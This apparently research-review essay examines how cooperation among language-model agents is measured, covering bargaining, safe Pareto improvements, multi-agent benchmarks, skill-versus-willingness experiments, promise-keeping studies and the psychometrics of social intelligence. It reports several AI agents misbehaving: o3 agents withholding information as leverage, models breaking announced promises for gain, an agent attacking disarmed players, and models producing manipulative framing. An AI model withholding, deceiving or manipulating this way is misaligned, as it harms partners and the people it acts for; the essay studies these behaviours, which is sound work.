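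A flexible agent can be exploited. If Anna's agent accepts A or C and Ben's accepts only C, they will settle on C, and Anna will get 5. Her developer could have done better with a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents may get nothing. This is similar to the race to commit first, except that both sides may sincerely believe they are being fair. The experiments were also easier than real bargaining in that the agents knew each other's payoffs.

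Choosing a common standard may not be enough if agents fail to follow it. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents negotiated after being aligned with different ethical theories. On the measure for utilitarianism, which favours the largest total welfare, an agent aligned with that theory scored 5.17, while one aligned with a theory that gives priority to the worse-off scored 5.54.

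### Gaining without agreeing on what is fair

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, suggest a way for parties to gain without agreeing on a welfare function. Their example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil. Each country lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. The commissions can send armies, so if both demand it, there is a war.

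The governments could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat a double demand as if it were as bad as war. Each government gives this instruction only if the other does too, since an unarmed country would otherwise risk invasion.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must assume without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
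| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country loses by the change, and both gain if the result would have been war. The change is therefore a safe Pareto improvement. The governments don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or how likely war was. In one equilibrium of the game, for example, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

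The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they treat two games alike if only the names and units differ. The second assumption is doubtful for language models because they are sensitive to wording.

Programs can do something similar after their demands clash, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls "renegotiation". Suppose Anna's program demands A, Ben's demands C, and both would accept a lottery if they clashed, with a 20% chance of A, a 20% chance of C and a 60% chance of no deal. The lottery is worth 3 to Anna and 1.4 to Ben, which is better than no deal for both. Each would still have done better by giving in to the other's demand (5 for her, 2 for him), so the lottery gives neither a reason to hold out against a firm demand.

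More recent work adds payments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players make their moves in a symbolic version of a game and commit in advance to what each result will mean in reality. In one version of Chicken, a double "dare" would give each driver −9, and any other result would give them a total of 6. The drivers could agree that after a symbolic double dare they will both swerve in reality, then pay a total of 24 to an outsider, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. Their incentives are therefore unchanged. The outsider has to buy the right to this payment from them beforehand. If each driver dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and the drivers keep that money whatever happens.

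Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven game sizes. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common, and larger on average. However, many games have more than one safe improvement, and the players may prefer different ones. Payments tended to make this disagreement worse, because they let one player take more of the gain and leave less for the other. So the question of fairness can return when players have to decide how to divide an improvement.

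### What benchmarks score

In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over territory until one wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, so every outcome is Pareto efficient, and efficiency can't be used to test cooperation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that all seven could do well. Each year, a player receives points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Disarming therefore raises a player's score, unless a neighbour takes advantage of it.

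A group's score was the seventh root of the Nash product of its seven players' points, which put it on the same scale as one player's points. If every player averages 4 points a year, the score is 4. If six average 5 and one gets nothing, the score is 0, although the total is higher. This makes it hard for a group to score well by sacrificing one of its members, but it depends on the designers' choice of zero points as the baseline.

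Of the models tested in 2023, GPT-4 scored highest when playing with copies of itself, and several models did no better than random moves. But a player that switched to an attacking strategy after the others had disarmed gained from it, and the other agents kept attributing peaceful motives to that player long after the attacks began. Mukobi and colleagues therefore report how exploitable agents are as well as how much welfare they achieve. Even an outcome that is excellent by every standard in the first table may depend on no player trying to exploit the others.

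GovSim tests whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish once a month, and whatever is left doubles, up to the limit. Together they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A follow-up, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), defines success as using the resource without depleting it. By that definition, agents that caught one ton each a month would succeed, although they would get only a tenth of the fish available to them.

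Piatti and colleagues therefore use several scores and say that no single number is enough. Efficiency is the total catch as a share of the largest sustainable catch. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the lake scenario and two similar ones.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Efficiency | Equality |
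|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.0% | 94.4% |

Equality scores are nearly the same for a group that ruined its resource in the first month and one that often preserved it for a year. These models are long out of date, but the scores would have the same weakness with better models.

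Other benchmarks use the sum of the parties' gains. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated the price of purchases and other terms, such as delivery speed. A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, but faster delivery increases the total if the buyer values it more than it costs the seller. Agents often reached deals but missed many chances to increase the total, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100. A test that only counted agreements would have made them look much better. Totals can also be misleading. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that similar totals could come from very different behaviour. Language models accepted most offers, people made concessions to be fair, and agents programmed to maximise their gains often rejected offers.

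*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) scores 41 models by whether they play closer to a Pareto efficient outcome or to an equilibrium. This method works when one efficient outcome is the obvious goal, but Anna and Ben have three efficient outcomes.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) instead scores each model by its own payoff, rescaled so that a player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. When agents could sign contracts with payments, the average score was 0.80, compared with 0.07 without any such mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash, without extended reasoning, scored 1.14. Full cooperation gives the largest total payoff in these games, so the model can only have earned the extra at other players' expense. A high individual score can therefore mean that an agent is good at cooperating, good at bargaining against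 weaker partners, or both.

### Whose welfare counts

A group can improve its score by removing members if exile does not count as failure. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents sharing a lake in a version of GovSim write laws, including laws that exiled someone. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if agents were exiled. When the lake could not feed all five agents, extended reasoning and a shared reserve of resources each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with the reserve kept all five.

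When agents act for people, the agents' payoffs may not be the right ones to count. Suppose Ben's agent thinks schedule C is worth 5 to him, but it is now worth only 1 because he has taken on evening work. The agents choose C and get a perfect score for equality, while Ben would have preferred either of the other schedules. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* therefore measures the welfare of agents and the welfare of their principals (the people they act for) separately. Agents with perfect skills should achieve the most welfare for themselves, but they achieve the most for their principals only if they also share their principals' preferences.

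The best agent for one person may not be the best for the group, as the contrast Dafoe and colleagues draw between individuals and planners suggests. Anna would like an agent that gets her schedule A, but a planner using the Nash product would want both agents to settle on B. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* points out that most people would choose an assistant that protected their own interests over one that always put the common good first. An agent that scores well by a planner's standard may therefore find few users unless it can also show each of them that they do better with it than without it.

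People outside the deal may matter too. If schedule A kept the neighbours awake and left them worse off by 3, its total would fall from 12 to 9, and B would have the largest total.

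## Whether skill at cooperating can be measured apart from willingness

Even when researchers agree on which outcomes count as success, a score measures how well a group did but not why. Agents may cooperate rarely because they are unwilling or because they are unable, and may cooperate often just because they are poor strategists.

Economists face the same problem when they study people. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) gave students in groups of four 50 tokens each in each of ten rounds. A token they kept earned them one cent, and a token they put into a common pot earned every member half a cent. Each contributed token therefore cost the giver half a cent, so a selfish student who understood the rules would contribute nothing. The students contributed 52.8% of their tokens. Other students played with three computers. They knew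 that their contributions would not affect the computers' contributions or benefit anyone else. They still contributed 28.6%, which suggests that about half of the apparent cooperation came from confusion.

This estimate assumes that both groups were equally confused. The rules may have been easier to grasp with computers, and some students may have given tokens away so as not to look greedy. Researchers still disagree about the role of confusion. According to *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), people playing with computers fall into the same types as people playing with humans, such as those who match what others give. Wang and colleagues later made participants pass a quiz on the rules first and reported that at most 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*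 (2024) that in one of the two experiments, 74% of participants got a further question about the game wrong after passing the quiz.

### Four ways to separate the two

| Method | What researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hold incentives fixed | Use easy situations with known payoffs | The agent sees the same game as they do |
| Pay for cooperation | Reward each helpful act | The payment changes what the agent wants, not what it understands |
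| Automate part of the task | Let a program do one part and the agent do the rest | The program does not make the agent's part harder |
| Vary the instructions | Ask the same agent to cooperate, then to compete | The new instruction changes only the agent's aims |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure dispositions with easy tasks, so that a lack of ability can't explain the result. In one example, an agent that likes red has to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference is enough to make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but only a strong preference would make it choose red if the blue pot held $200. Nearly any model can compare the two numbers, so its mistakes show how strong its preference is. The researchers found that dispositions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and that disposition and capability together predicted success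 better than either alone. They tested colour preference, attitude to risk, sociability and readiness to answer without knowing, but not cooperation, which is harder to measure this way because the right choice usually depends on another agent.

### Checking which game the agent is playing

Researchers who want to hold incentives fixed must first write scenarios with the incentives they intend. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, found this surprisingly difficult. They asked paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write many different stories that were all Prisoner's Dilemmas. Numerical payoffs confused the writers, so the researchers described the game by three properties instead. Both parties must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each must prefer to defect whatever the other does, and what one gains by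 defecting must come at the other's expense. The writers had to explain why their story had each property. They also had to say whether the parties would meet again, because repetition changes the incentives.

Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 dilemmas that people wrote, and many of the rejected ones were really Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Workers accepted 136 of the model's 400 stories. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the stories, they disagreed with the workers on 85% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

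Such errors can easily make an agent look willing to cooperate when it isn't. Suppose 40 of 100 supposed dilemmas are really Stag Hunts, and a selfish agent expects its partners to hunt stag. It cooperates in those 40 because that gives it the highest payoff and defects in the other 60, so the researcher records a 40% cooperation rate even though the agent is only serving its own interests.

Multiple-choice tests that offer only "cooperate" and "defect" also can't measure the ability to find a better option, which is a useful part of cooperating. When Chan and colleagues let a later GPT-3 model give advice in its own words, it proposed something outside the listed options in 15 of 36 conversations, often suggesting that the parties talk or negotiate.

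### Changing the instructions

Chan and colleagues also asked the models to play different characters. As a "game theorist", the largest GPT-3 model they tested cooperated much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and offered fewer equal splits of money. It could make the selfish choice, so its usual cooperation was not simply a failure to identify that option. But telling it that the parties would meet only once, or would keep meeting indefinitely, hardly changed its choices, though a good strategist would take this into account. The model may just have associated game theorists with defection, without working out the consequences of defecting.

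Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, tested subtler changes in instructions. They asked seven models for help with ten local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. When asked for a fair compromise, the two Claude models that took this part of the test got top marks. All seven models then wrote two versions of a speech for one side. In the first, they were to openly acknowledge an opponent's strongest concern. In the second, they were to use "the sharpest framing", keep caveats brief and give the opposition less space. On five-point scales, the second version scored on average 1.17 points higher for manipulation and 1.67 points lower for respect for dissent.

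The strongest models had just shown that they could represent opponents fairly, so lack of skill doesn't explain the change. But the user had asked for shorter caveats, which makes it less clear what the change measures. A model that complied may have had little regard for the opponents or a strong tendency to obey.

Claude Haiku refused or redirected every openly manipulative request to pretend that reasonable people already agreed, so it looked perfectly safe on those requests. Yet it drifted as far as any other model under the subtler pressure. Shah and colleagues conclude that a test of only blatant requests measures refusal and can fail to reveal an agent's disposition. Their test is small, and its main judge was another Claude model.

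### When helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate skill from willingness by automating part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they had ten copies of one model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could send as many messages as they liked, and they kept any piece they sent.

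A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it and nothing for those that had helped, so a selfish agent would have been indifferent between sharing and withholding. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue, which should have been enough to make them share.

The best policy is simple. Each agent asks for everything it lacks, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task as soon as it can. Agents ask in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

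Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, a program asked for every missing piece in every round and the agents decided whether to send it, so poor results should mean that they were not sharing. With automated replies, the program truthfully answered every request. The agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so poor results should mean that they were not competent enough. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204, averaged over five runs.

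| Model | Baseline | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly at baseline, apparently for opposite reasons. o3 did no better when a program made its requests, but did almost perfectly when a program handled its sharing. Flash shared well when requests came automatically, but did poorly when it had to ask and submit for itself, even with every request answered. A single score would have made their problems look similar.

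The agents' private thoughts support this reading of o3. Each agent wrote them down before acting in every round, and the researchers searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although holding it back could only reduce the group's revenue.

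Performance at baseline had almost no correlation (0.16) with general capability, which the researchers estimated from Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The baseline score also combines sharing with execution, so it could hide a correlation between general capability and one of them.

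### Unwilling or overloaded

Yadav and colleagues group o3-mini and GPT-5-mini with o3 as models that fail mainly because they don't share. This is hard to accept for o3-mini, whose score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when a program took over its requests. If o3-mini were unwilling to share, it should have been just as unwilling at baseline, when it answered 94.6% of requests.

| Model | Requests answered, baseline | Requests answered, automated requests | Ready tasks submitted, baseline | Ready tasks submitted, automated requests |
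|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |

With automated requests, o3-mini left almost 40% of its ready tasks unsubmitted. Submitting them involved no one else and would have earned the agent money, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains this. Even more strangely, GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before but completed half as many tasks.

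A likely explanation is that the agents had too much to deal with. At the start, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so it also receives about seven requests in the first round. The program repeats unanswered requests, and a backlog can build up. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3.

The drop in sharing probably mattered too. If an agent needs four pieces from others and every request has the same independent chance of an answer, it gets all four in one round of asking about 80% of the time at the baseline rate and 34% of the time at the lower one. But there is little sign that o3-mini withheld information on purpose. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the phrases so common in o3's, even though it averaged just 27.2 tasks in those runs.

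The appendix also describes groups of 20 agents, which might have shown directly whether more requests cause more failures. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted appears to fall from 95.4% to 46.8%, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that agents "struggle to process requests". However, 46.8% is o3-mini's total of 187 tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. The same calculation for ten agents gives 51.4%, so the real change was small. The response rates don't answer the question either. Every rate for 20 agents is 85% of the rate for ten, even for the program that follows the best policy, so the two sets were probably not measured separately. Elsewhere, the appendix gives o3-mini's baseline response rate as 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini did not share less with automated requests, and unwillingness explains even less of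 its fall.

A better test would automate submission as well and vary how many requests each agent receives. An overloaded agent would answer a smaller share as the number of requests rose, while an unwilling agent would hold back even if it received only one request. Nobody appears to have published such a test or a reply to the original experiment. The evidence that o3 was unwilling is much stronger, because its results hardly changed with automated requests and it gave reasons for withholding in its notes.

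### Rules and payments

Yadav and colleagues also tried to fix the failures. They either gave the agents the best policy as three rules or paid them $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared. If the diagnosis was right, the rules should help models that can't work out how to cooperate, and the payments should help those that can but don't.

The payment raised o3's output from 34.4 tasks to 100, while the rules raised it to only 62.8. Neither made much difference to the two best models. The rules doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and the payment raised it by 75%. Yadav and colleagues treat this as evidence that GPT-5-mini lacked competence, although they had earlier classed it as unwilling to share.

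The payment to o3 did not work quite as the theory predicts, because it changed more than o3's willingness to share. The proportion of requests o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the proportion of its own ready tasks that it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. Paying an agent to help others should not make it better at submitting its own work. Perhaps the payment made o3 stop haggling, which left it more attention for everything else.

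In a third variation, the researchers hid the other agents' earnings, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. This helped o3-mini more than any other variation, and it completed 29% more tasks. The researchers suspect that comparing earnings had made agents competitive. But the shorter prompt also gave o3-mini less to process, so overload could explain the result just as well.

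### Keeping promises

A deeper objection is that no experiment can separate skill from willingness in some traits. One such trait is commitment, one of Dafoe and colleagues' four capabilities. Without a contract or inspectable code, an agent can commit itself only if others expect it to keep its word, and they have good reason to expect this only if it usually does.

Suppose Ben has parts worth 5 to him, and Anna could use them to build something worth 12 to her. She promises to pay him 8 when it is finished. If she keeps her promise, he gains 3 and she gains 4. If she breaks it, he loses 5. Ben should therefore hand over the parts only if he thinks the chance that she will pay is above 62.5%. They make the deal if Anna has kept nine of her last ten promises, but not if she has kept five, however well she plans or negotiates, so her ability to make the deal depends on her disposition to keep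 promises.

An experimenter could partly separate Anna's credibility from her reliability by showing Ben a false record of her past behaviour. Ben would then give her the parts even if she were unreliable, and the experimenter could see whether she paid. But outside the laboratory, her record comes from how she behaves, so she can't stay credible for long without being reliable. A measure of what an agent can achieve with partners who know it will therefore always include some of its dispositions.

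Researchers can still study willingness to keep a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), language models publicly announce their moves in one-round games and can then play differently. Because the researchers know every payoff, they can list each opportunity to break a promise and check who would benefit, which separates selfish betrayals from pointless ones. The models often broke their word when they stood to gain. Tests of cooperation can miss this behaviour. *When Agents Lie* (2026), which extends the work to repeated games, notes that an earlier benchmark measured whether cooperation lasted but not whether agents did what they had announced.

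Keeping promises also takes skill. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping, as when a chatbot that cannot act between conversations offers to send a reminder next week. Even a sincere agent will fail to keep such a promise, so to be trustworthy, an agent has to know what it can do.

A cooperative agent also has to know when a promise no longer applies. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), language models make promises in a simulated workplace chat, and someone later tells them not to bother. Only the person who received the promise can release the model from it. Smaller models tended to carry on even when that person had released them, while larger models and those with extended reasoning dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to. If researchers counted only kept promises, the smaller models would look more trustworthy, partly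 because they had done work that nobody wanted any more.

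## Whether social ability is separate from general intelligence

Even if researchers could remove willingness from a test of cooperation, the remaining skill might just be general capability. A model that reasons well will usually also be good at predicting partners and comparing offers. For about a century, psychologists have repeatedly tried to write tests of social ability in people that measure something other than intelligence, and the difficulties they have had also apply to tests of machines.

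### How a separate ability would show up

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) reports average correlations between such tests of about 0.30 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Charles Spearman explained this pattern by a single general factor, *g*. He used factor analysis, a way to search for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could produce all the correlations among a set of tests. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If a single factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

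Suppose many people take four tests, with these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number patterns | Reading faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number patterns** | 0.56 | | |
| **Reading faces** | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| **Negotiating** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

A single factor with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number patterns, 0.6 for reading faces and 0.5 for negotiating reproduces every correlation except the one between the two social tests. It predicts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for that pair, half the actual 0.60. The social tests must share something that the other two lack, and a second, social factor would account for it.

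Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The social tests in the table meet both criteria, since their correlation with each other is 0.60, higher than any of their correlations with vocabulary or number patterns.

But scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share a format, even if they measure different abilities. If both social tests were questionnaires and the other two tests had right answers, people who describe themselves favourably would do well on both social tests, however they treat others. Careful researchers therefore measure each ability in at least two ways.

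Many intelligence researchers now use a hierarchy called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. It has general intelligence (*g*) at the top, 10 to 15 broad abilities (such as reasoning about shapes or quantities) below it, and specific tests at the bottom. A broad ability can depend heavily on *g* and still be distinct, so whether social ability is separate is partly a question of degree.

### From Thorndike to Guilford

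The psychologist E. L. Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into three kinds, for dealing with things, ideas and people. He defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". He doubted that psychologists could test it in a laboratory, because it requires real people to respond to and time to respond.

In the 1920s, researchers at George Washington University tried to measure social intelligence with a written test. Its questions covered judgement in social situations, memory for names and faces, and recognising the state of mind behind a remark. In 1928, Thelma Hunt reported that the scores correlated 0.54 with a test of ordinary mental ability. Robert Thorndike and Stein concluded in 1937 that the social test depended so much on skill with words and ideas that it hid differences in social intelligence. A large vocabulary could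 help someone choose the tactful answer even if they lacked social skill.

David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, thought social intelligence was general intelligence applied to social situations. In one of his tests, people arranged cartoon panels to tell a story. Some psychologists took this as a measure of social understanding, but Wechsler saw no reason to score social ability separately.

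J. P. Guilford divided the ability to deal with other people's behaviour into 30 separate abilities. His theory sorted abilities by their content, the mental operation involved and the kind of result, with five operations and six kinds of result for each type of content. In 1965, O'Sullivan, Guilford and de Mille tested 306 high-school students for six of the 30 abilities and found six factors, largely distinct from verbal and spatial ability. However, their analysis required the factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have revealed a general factor behind them. Horn and Knapp later showed that Guilford's usual way of fitting factors to his theory gave similar support to randomly generated theories.

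Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, reviewed the later evidence. The table gives the ranges of correlations they report.

| Measures compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Different social abilities | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Social and academic abilities | 0.13 to 0.79 |
| Different emotional abilities | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Emotional abilities and verbal intelligence | 0.16 to 0.40 |

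The social measures often correlated with academic measures as strongly as with each other, which is poor discriminant validity. But a model with a single factor for all the social and academic measures did not fit the data in any of the three studies that tested it. Kang and colleagues consider these studies the strongest because they measured each ability in several ways.

Kang and colleagues also describe a study that combined social knowledge and the ability to solve new social problems into one social factor, with loadings of 0.50. The matching academic factor had loadings of 0.60. The two factors correlated at 0.37, but a model that set this correlation to zero fitted the data about as well. Kang and colleagues point out that, by some standards, an ability unrelated to other mental abilities doesn't count as a form of intelligence. A social test can therefore fail to show a separate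 form of intelligence if it correlates too weakly with general intelligence, as well as too strongly.

Evidence that people who score high on social tests deal well with others is also limited. In one experiment, social tests explained 18% of the variation in how effectively people behaved in an interview, and academic tests explained 13%.

Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, describe a different approach, which treats social intelligence as a person's knowledge of the social world. On this account, ranking people on a single scale may mean little, because a diplomat and a market trader could each know a great deal that would be useless in the other's job.

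### Emotional intelligence

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence in 1990 as a narrower ability than social intelligence. They later defined it as the ability to perceive emotions, use them in thinking, understand them and manage them. Its narrower scope made it easier to test.

Many popular tests of emotional intelligence are questionnaires that measure how people see themselves. *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* gives the example statement "I usually find it difficult to regulate my emotions". According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence*, people can easily agree that they are sensitive to others' feelings, and the scores overlap heavily with established measures of personality. In ability tests, people solve problems, such as identifying the emotion that someone in a short story would feel. Only ability tests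 can show whether emotional skill belongs with other mental abilities.

But someone has to decide which answers are right. For their best-known test, the MSCEIT, Mayer, Salovey and Caruso recommended a vote among experts. If 81% of the experts chose an answer, anyone who gave it received 0.81 points. This method can penalise the most perceptive people. Suppose 70% of a panel mistakes a polite smile for a happy one, and the other 30% recognise it as polite. A test-taker who also recognises it as polite gets 0.30 points, less than the 0.70 they would get for making the majority's mistake.

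*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) describes a revised scoring procedure for the test. Eight psychologists received summaries of the research, discussed their disagreements and dropped questions that had no clear answer. This makes the scoring easier to defend, but it may also remove subtle cases, where skill would matter most. Researchers who test AI agents in games have an advantage because they can calculate the best reply to a known partner from the payoffs.

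The best-known evidence that emotional intelligence fits into the standard hierarchy of mental abilities comes from MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*. They gave 688 college students the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, and tests of five other broad abilities, then compared several models of how these abilities are related. They concluded that emotional intelligence could be a broad ability beneath general intelligence (*g*), like fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or visual processing. This would make it related to *g* but not identical to it.

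*Show Me What You Got* notes that MacCann and colleagues used only one emotional test, which did not cover the ability to express emotions. The factor might partly reflect how that test works. The developers of the new version report that emotional intelligence correlates at about 0.60 with other broad abilities after correction for measurement error. Their pilot study of 523 people shows that building a coherent test is still hard. Of the 153 questions, 137 loaded positively on a general emotional factor, but even a loading slightly above zero counted as positive. Four of the twelve question types did not hold together well, including those about faces and videos.

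Bryan and Mayer looked for a wider divide, between abilities that concern people and abilities that concern things. They collected 2,322 correlations from 87 studies, excluding questionnaires. They classed social, emotional and personal intelligence (reasoning about one's own and others' personalities) as people-centred, and spatial, quantitative and fluid abilities as thing-centred. They conclude that the results clearly support the distinction. Because the data come from many studies, the separation is hard to dismiss as an accident of one sample, but tests of the same kind often share a format, which can raise the correlations within each group. Mayer also helped create the theory of emotional intelligence.

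Social ability may correlate more strongly with general intelligence when the tests are more lifelike. In *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* (2026), people identified the emotions on natural and posed faces. Their accuracy correlated with general cognitive ability at 0.37 for natural faces and 0.21 for posed ones. An earlier meta-analysis of similar tests found an overall correlation of 0.19. Natural expressions are often more ambiguous, so interpreting them may take more reasoning. If the same is true of cooperation, realistic negotiations could be worse than simple games at separating social skill from intelligence.

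### Intelligent groups

Dafoe and colleagues define social intelligence as an ability of groups, and a group may do well for reasons that tests of its members don't measure. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The tasks included solving puzzles, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, with 40 groups of three, one factor explained 43% of the variation in scores, and the next explained only 18%.

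This collective factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Its correlation with their average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes was 0.26. Groups also did better when members shared speaking turns more equally. These results suggested that a group's intelligence depends considerably on how its members work together.

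Critics questioned whether the factor exists and whether it is independent of individual intelligence. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the original data and later samples, and found that a general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also showed that such a factor could appear to exist if a few groups made little effort on every task. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2017) found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups and that equal turn-taking had no benefit.

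Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found support for a collective factor and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This evidence is much stronger than the first study's because it covers many more groups, but the researchers included Woolley and others who first proposed the factor. In the same year, Rowe, Hattie and Hester combined results from 857 groups and found that the collective factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. Most of the studies had not controlled for members' intelligence, so Rowe and colleagues advised against accepting the factor until others had replicated it independently.

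If teams of AI systems had a collective factor, predicting a team's results from tests of single agents would be risky. But that factor would not show that any one agent has a general ability to cooperate. To test for that ability, researchers would have to move agents between teams and see whether some improved nearly every team they joined.

### Factors among language models

The same statistical methods can be applied to AI models by treating each model like a person in the sample. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

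Models' abilities look even more unified in more recent results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. If this factor were the only link between the benchmarks, any two would correlate at 0.58 or more, which is higher than is typical for mental tests in people. The paper interprets this partly as a sign that current benchmarks are too similar.

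A factor analysis cannot detect an ability that none of its tests measure. The ability profiles from the Concordia contest covered social skills, but every agent in the contest ran on the same language model, so the profiles could not show how those skills vary with a model's general capability.

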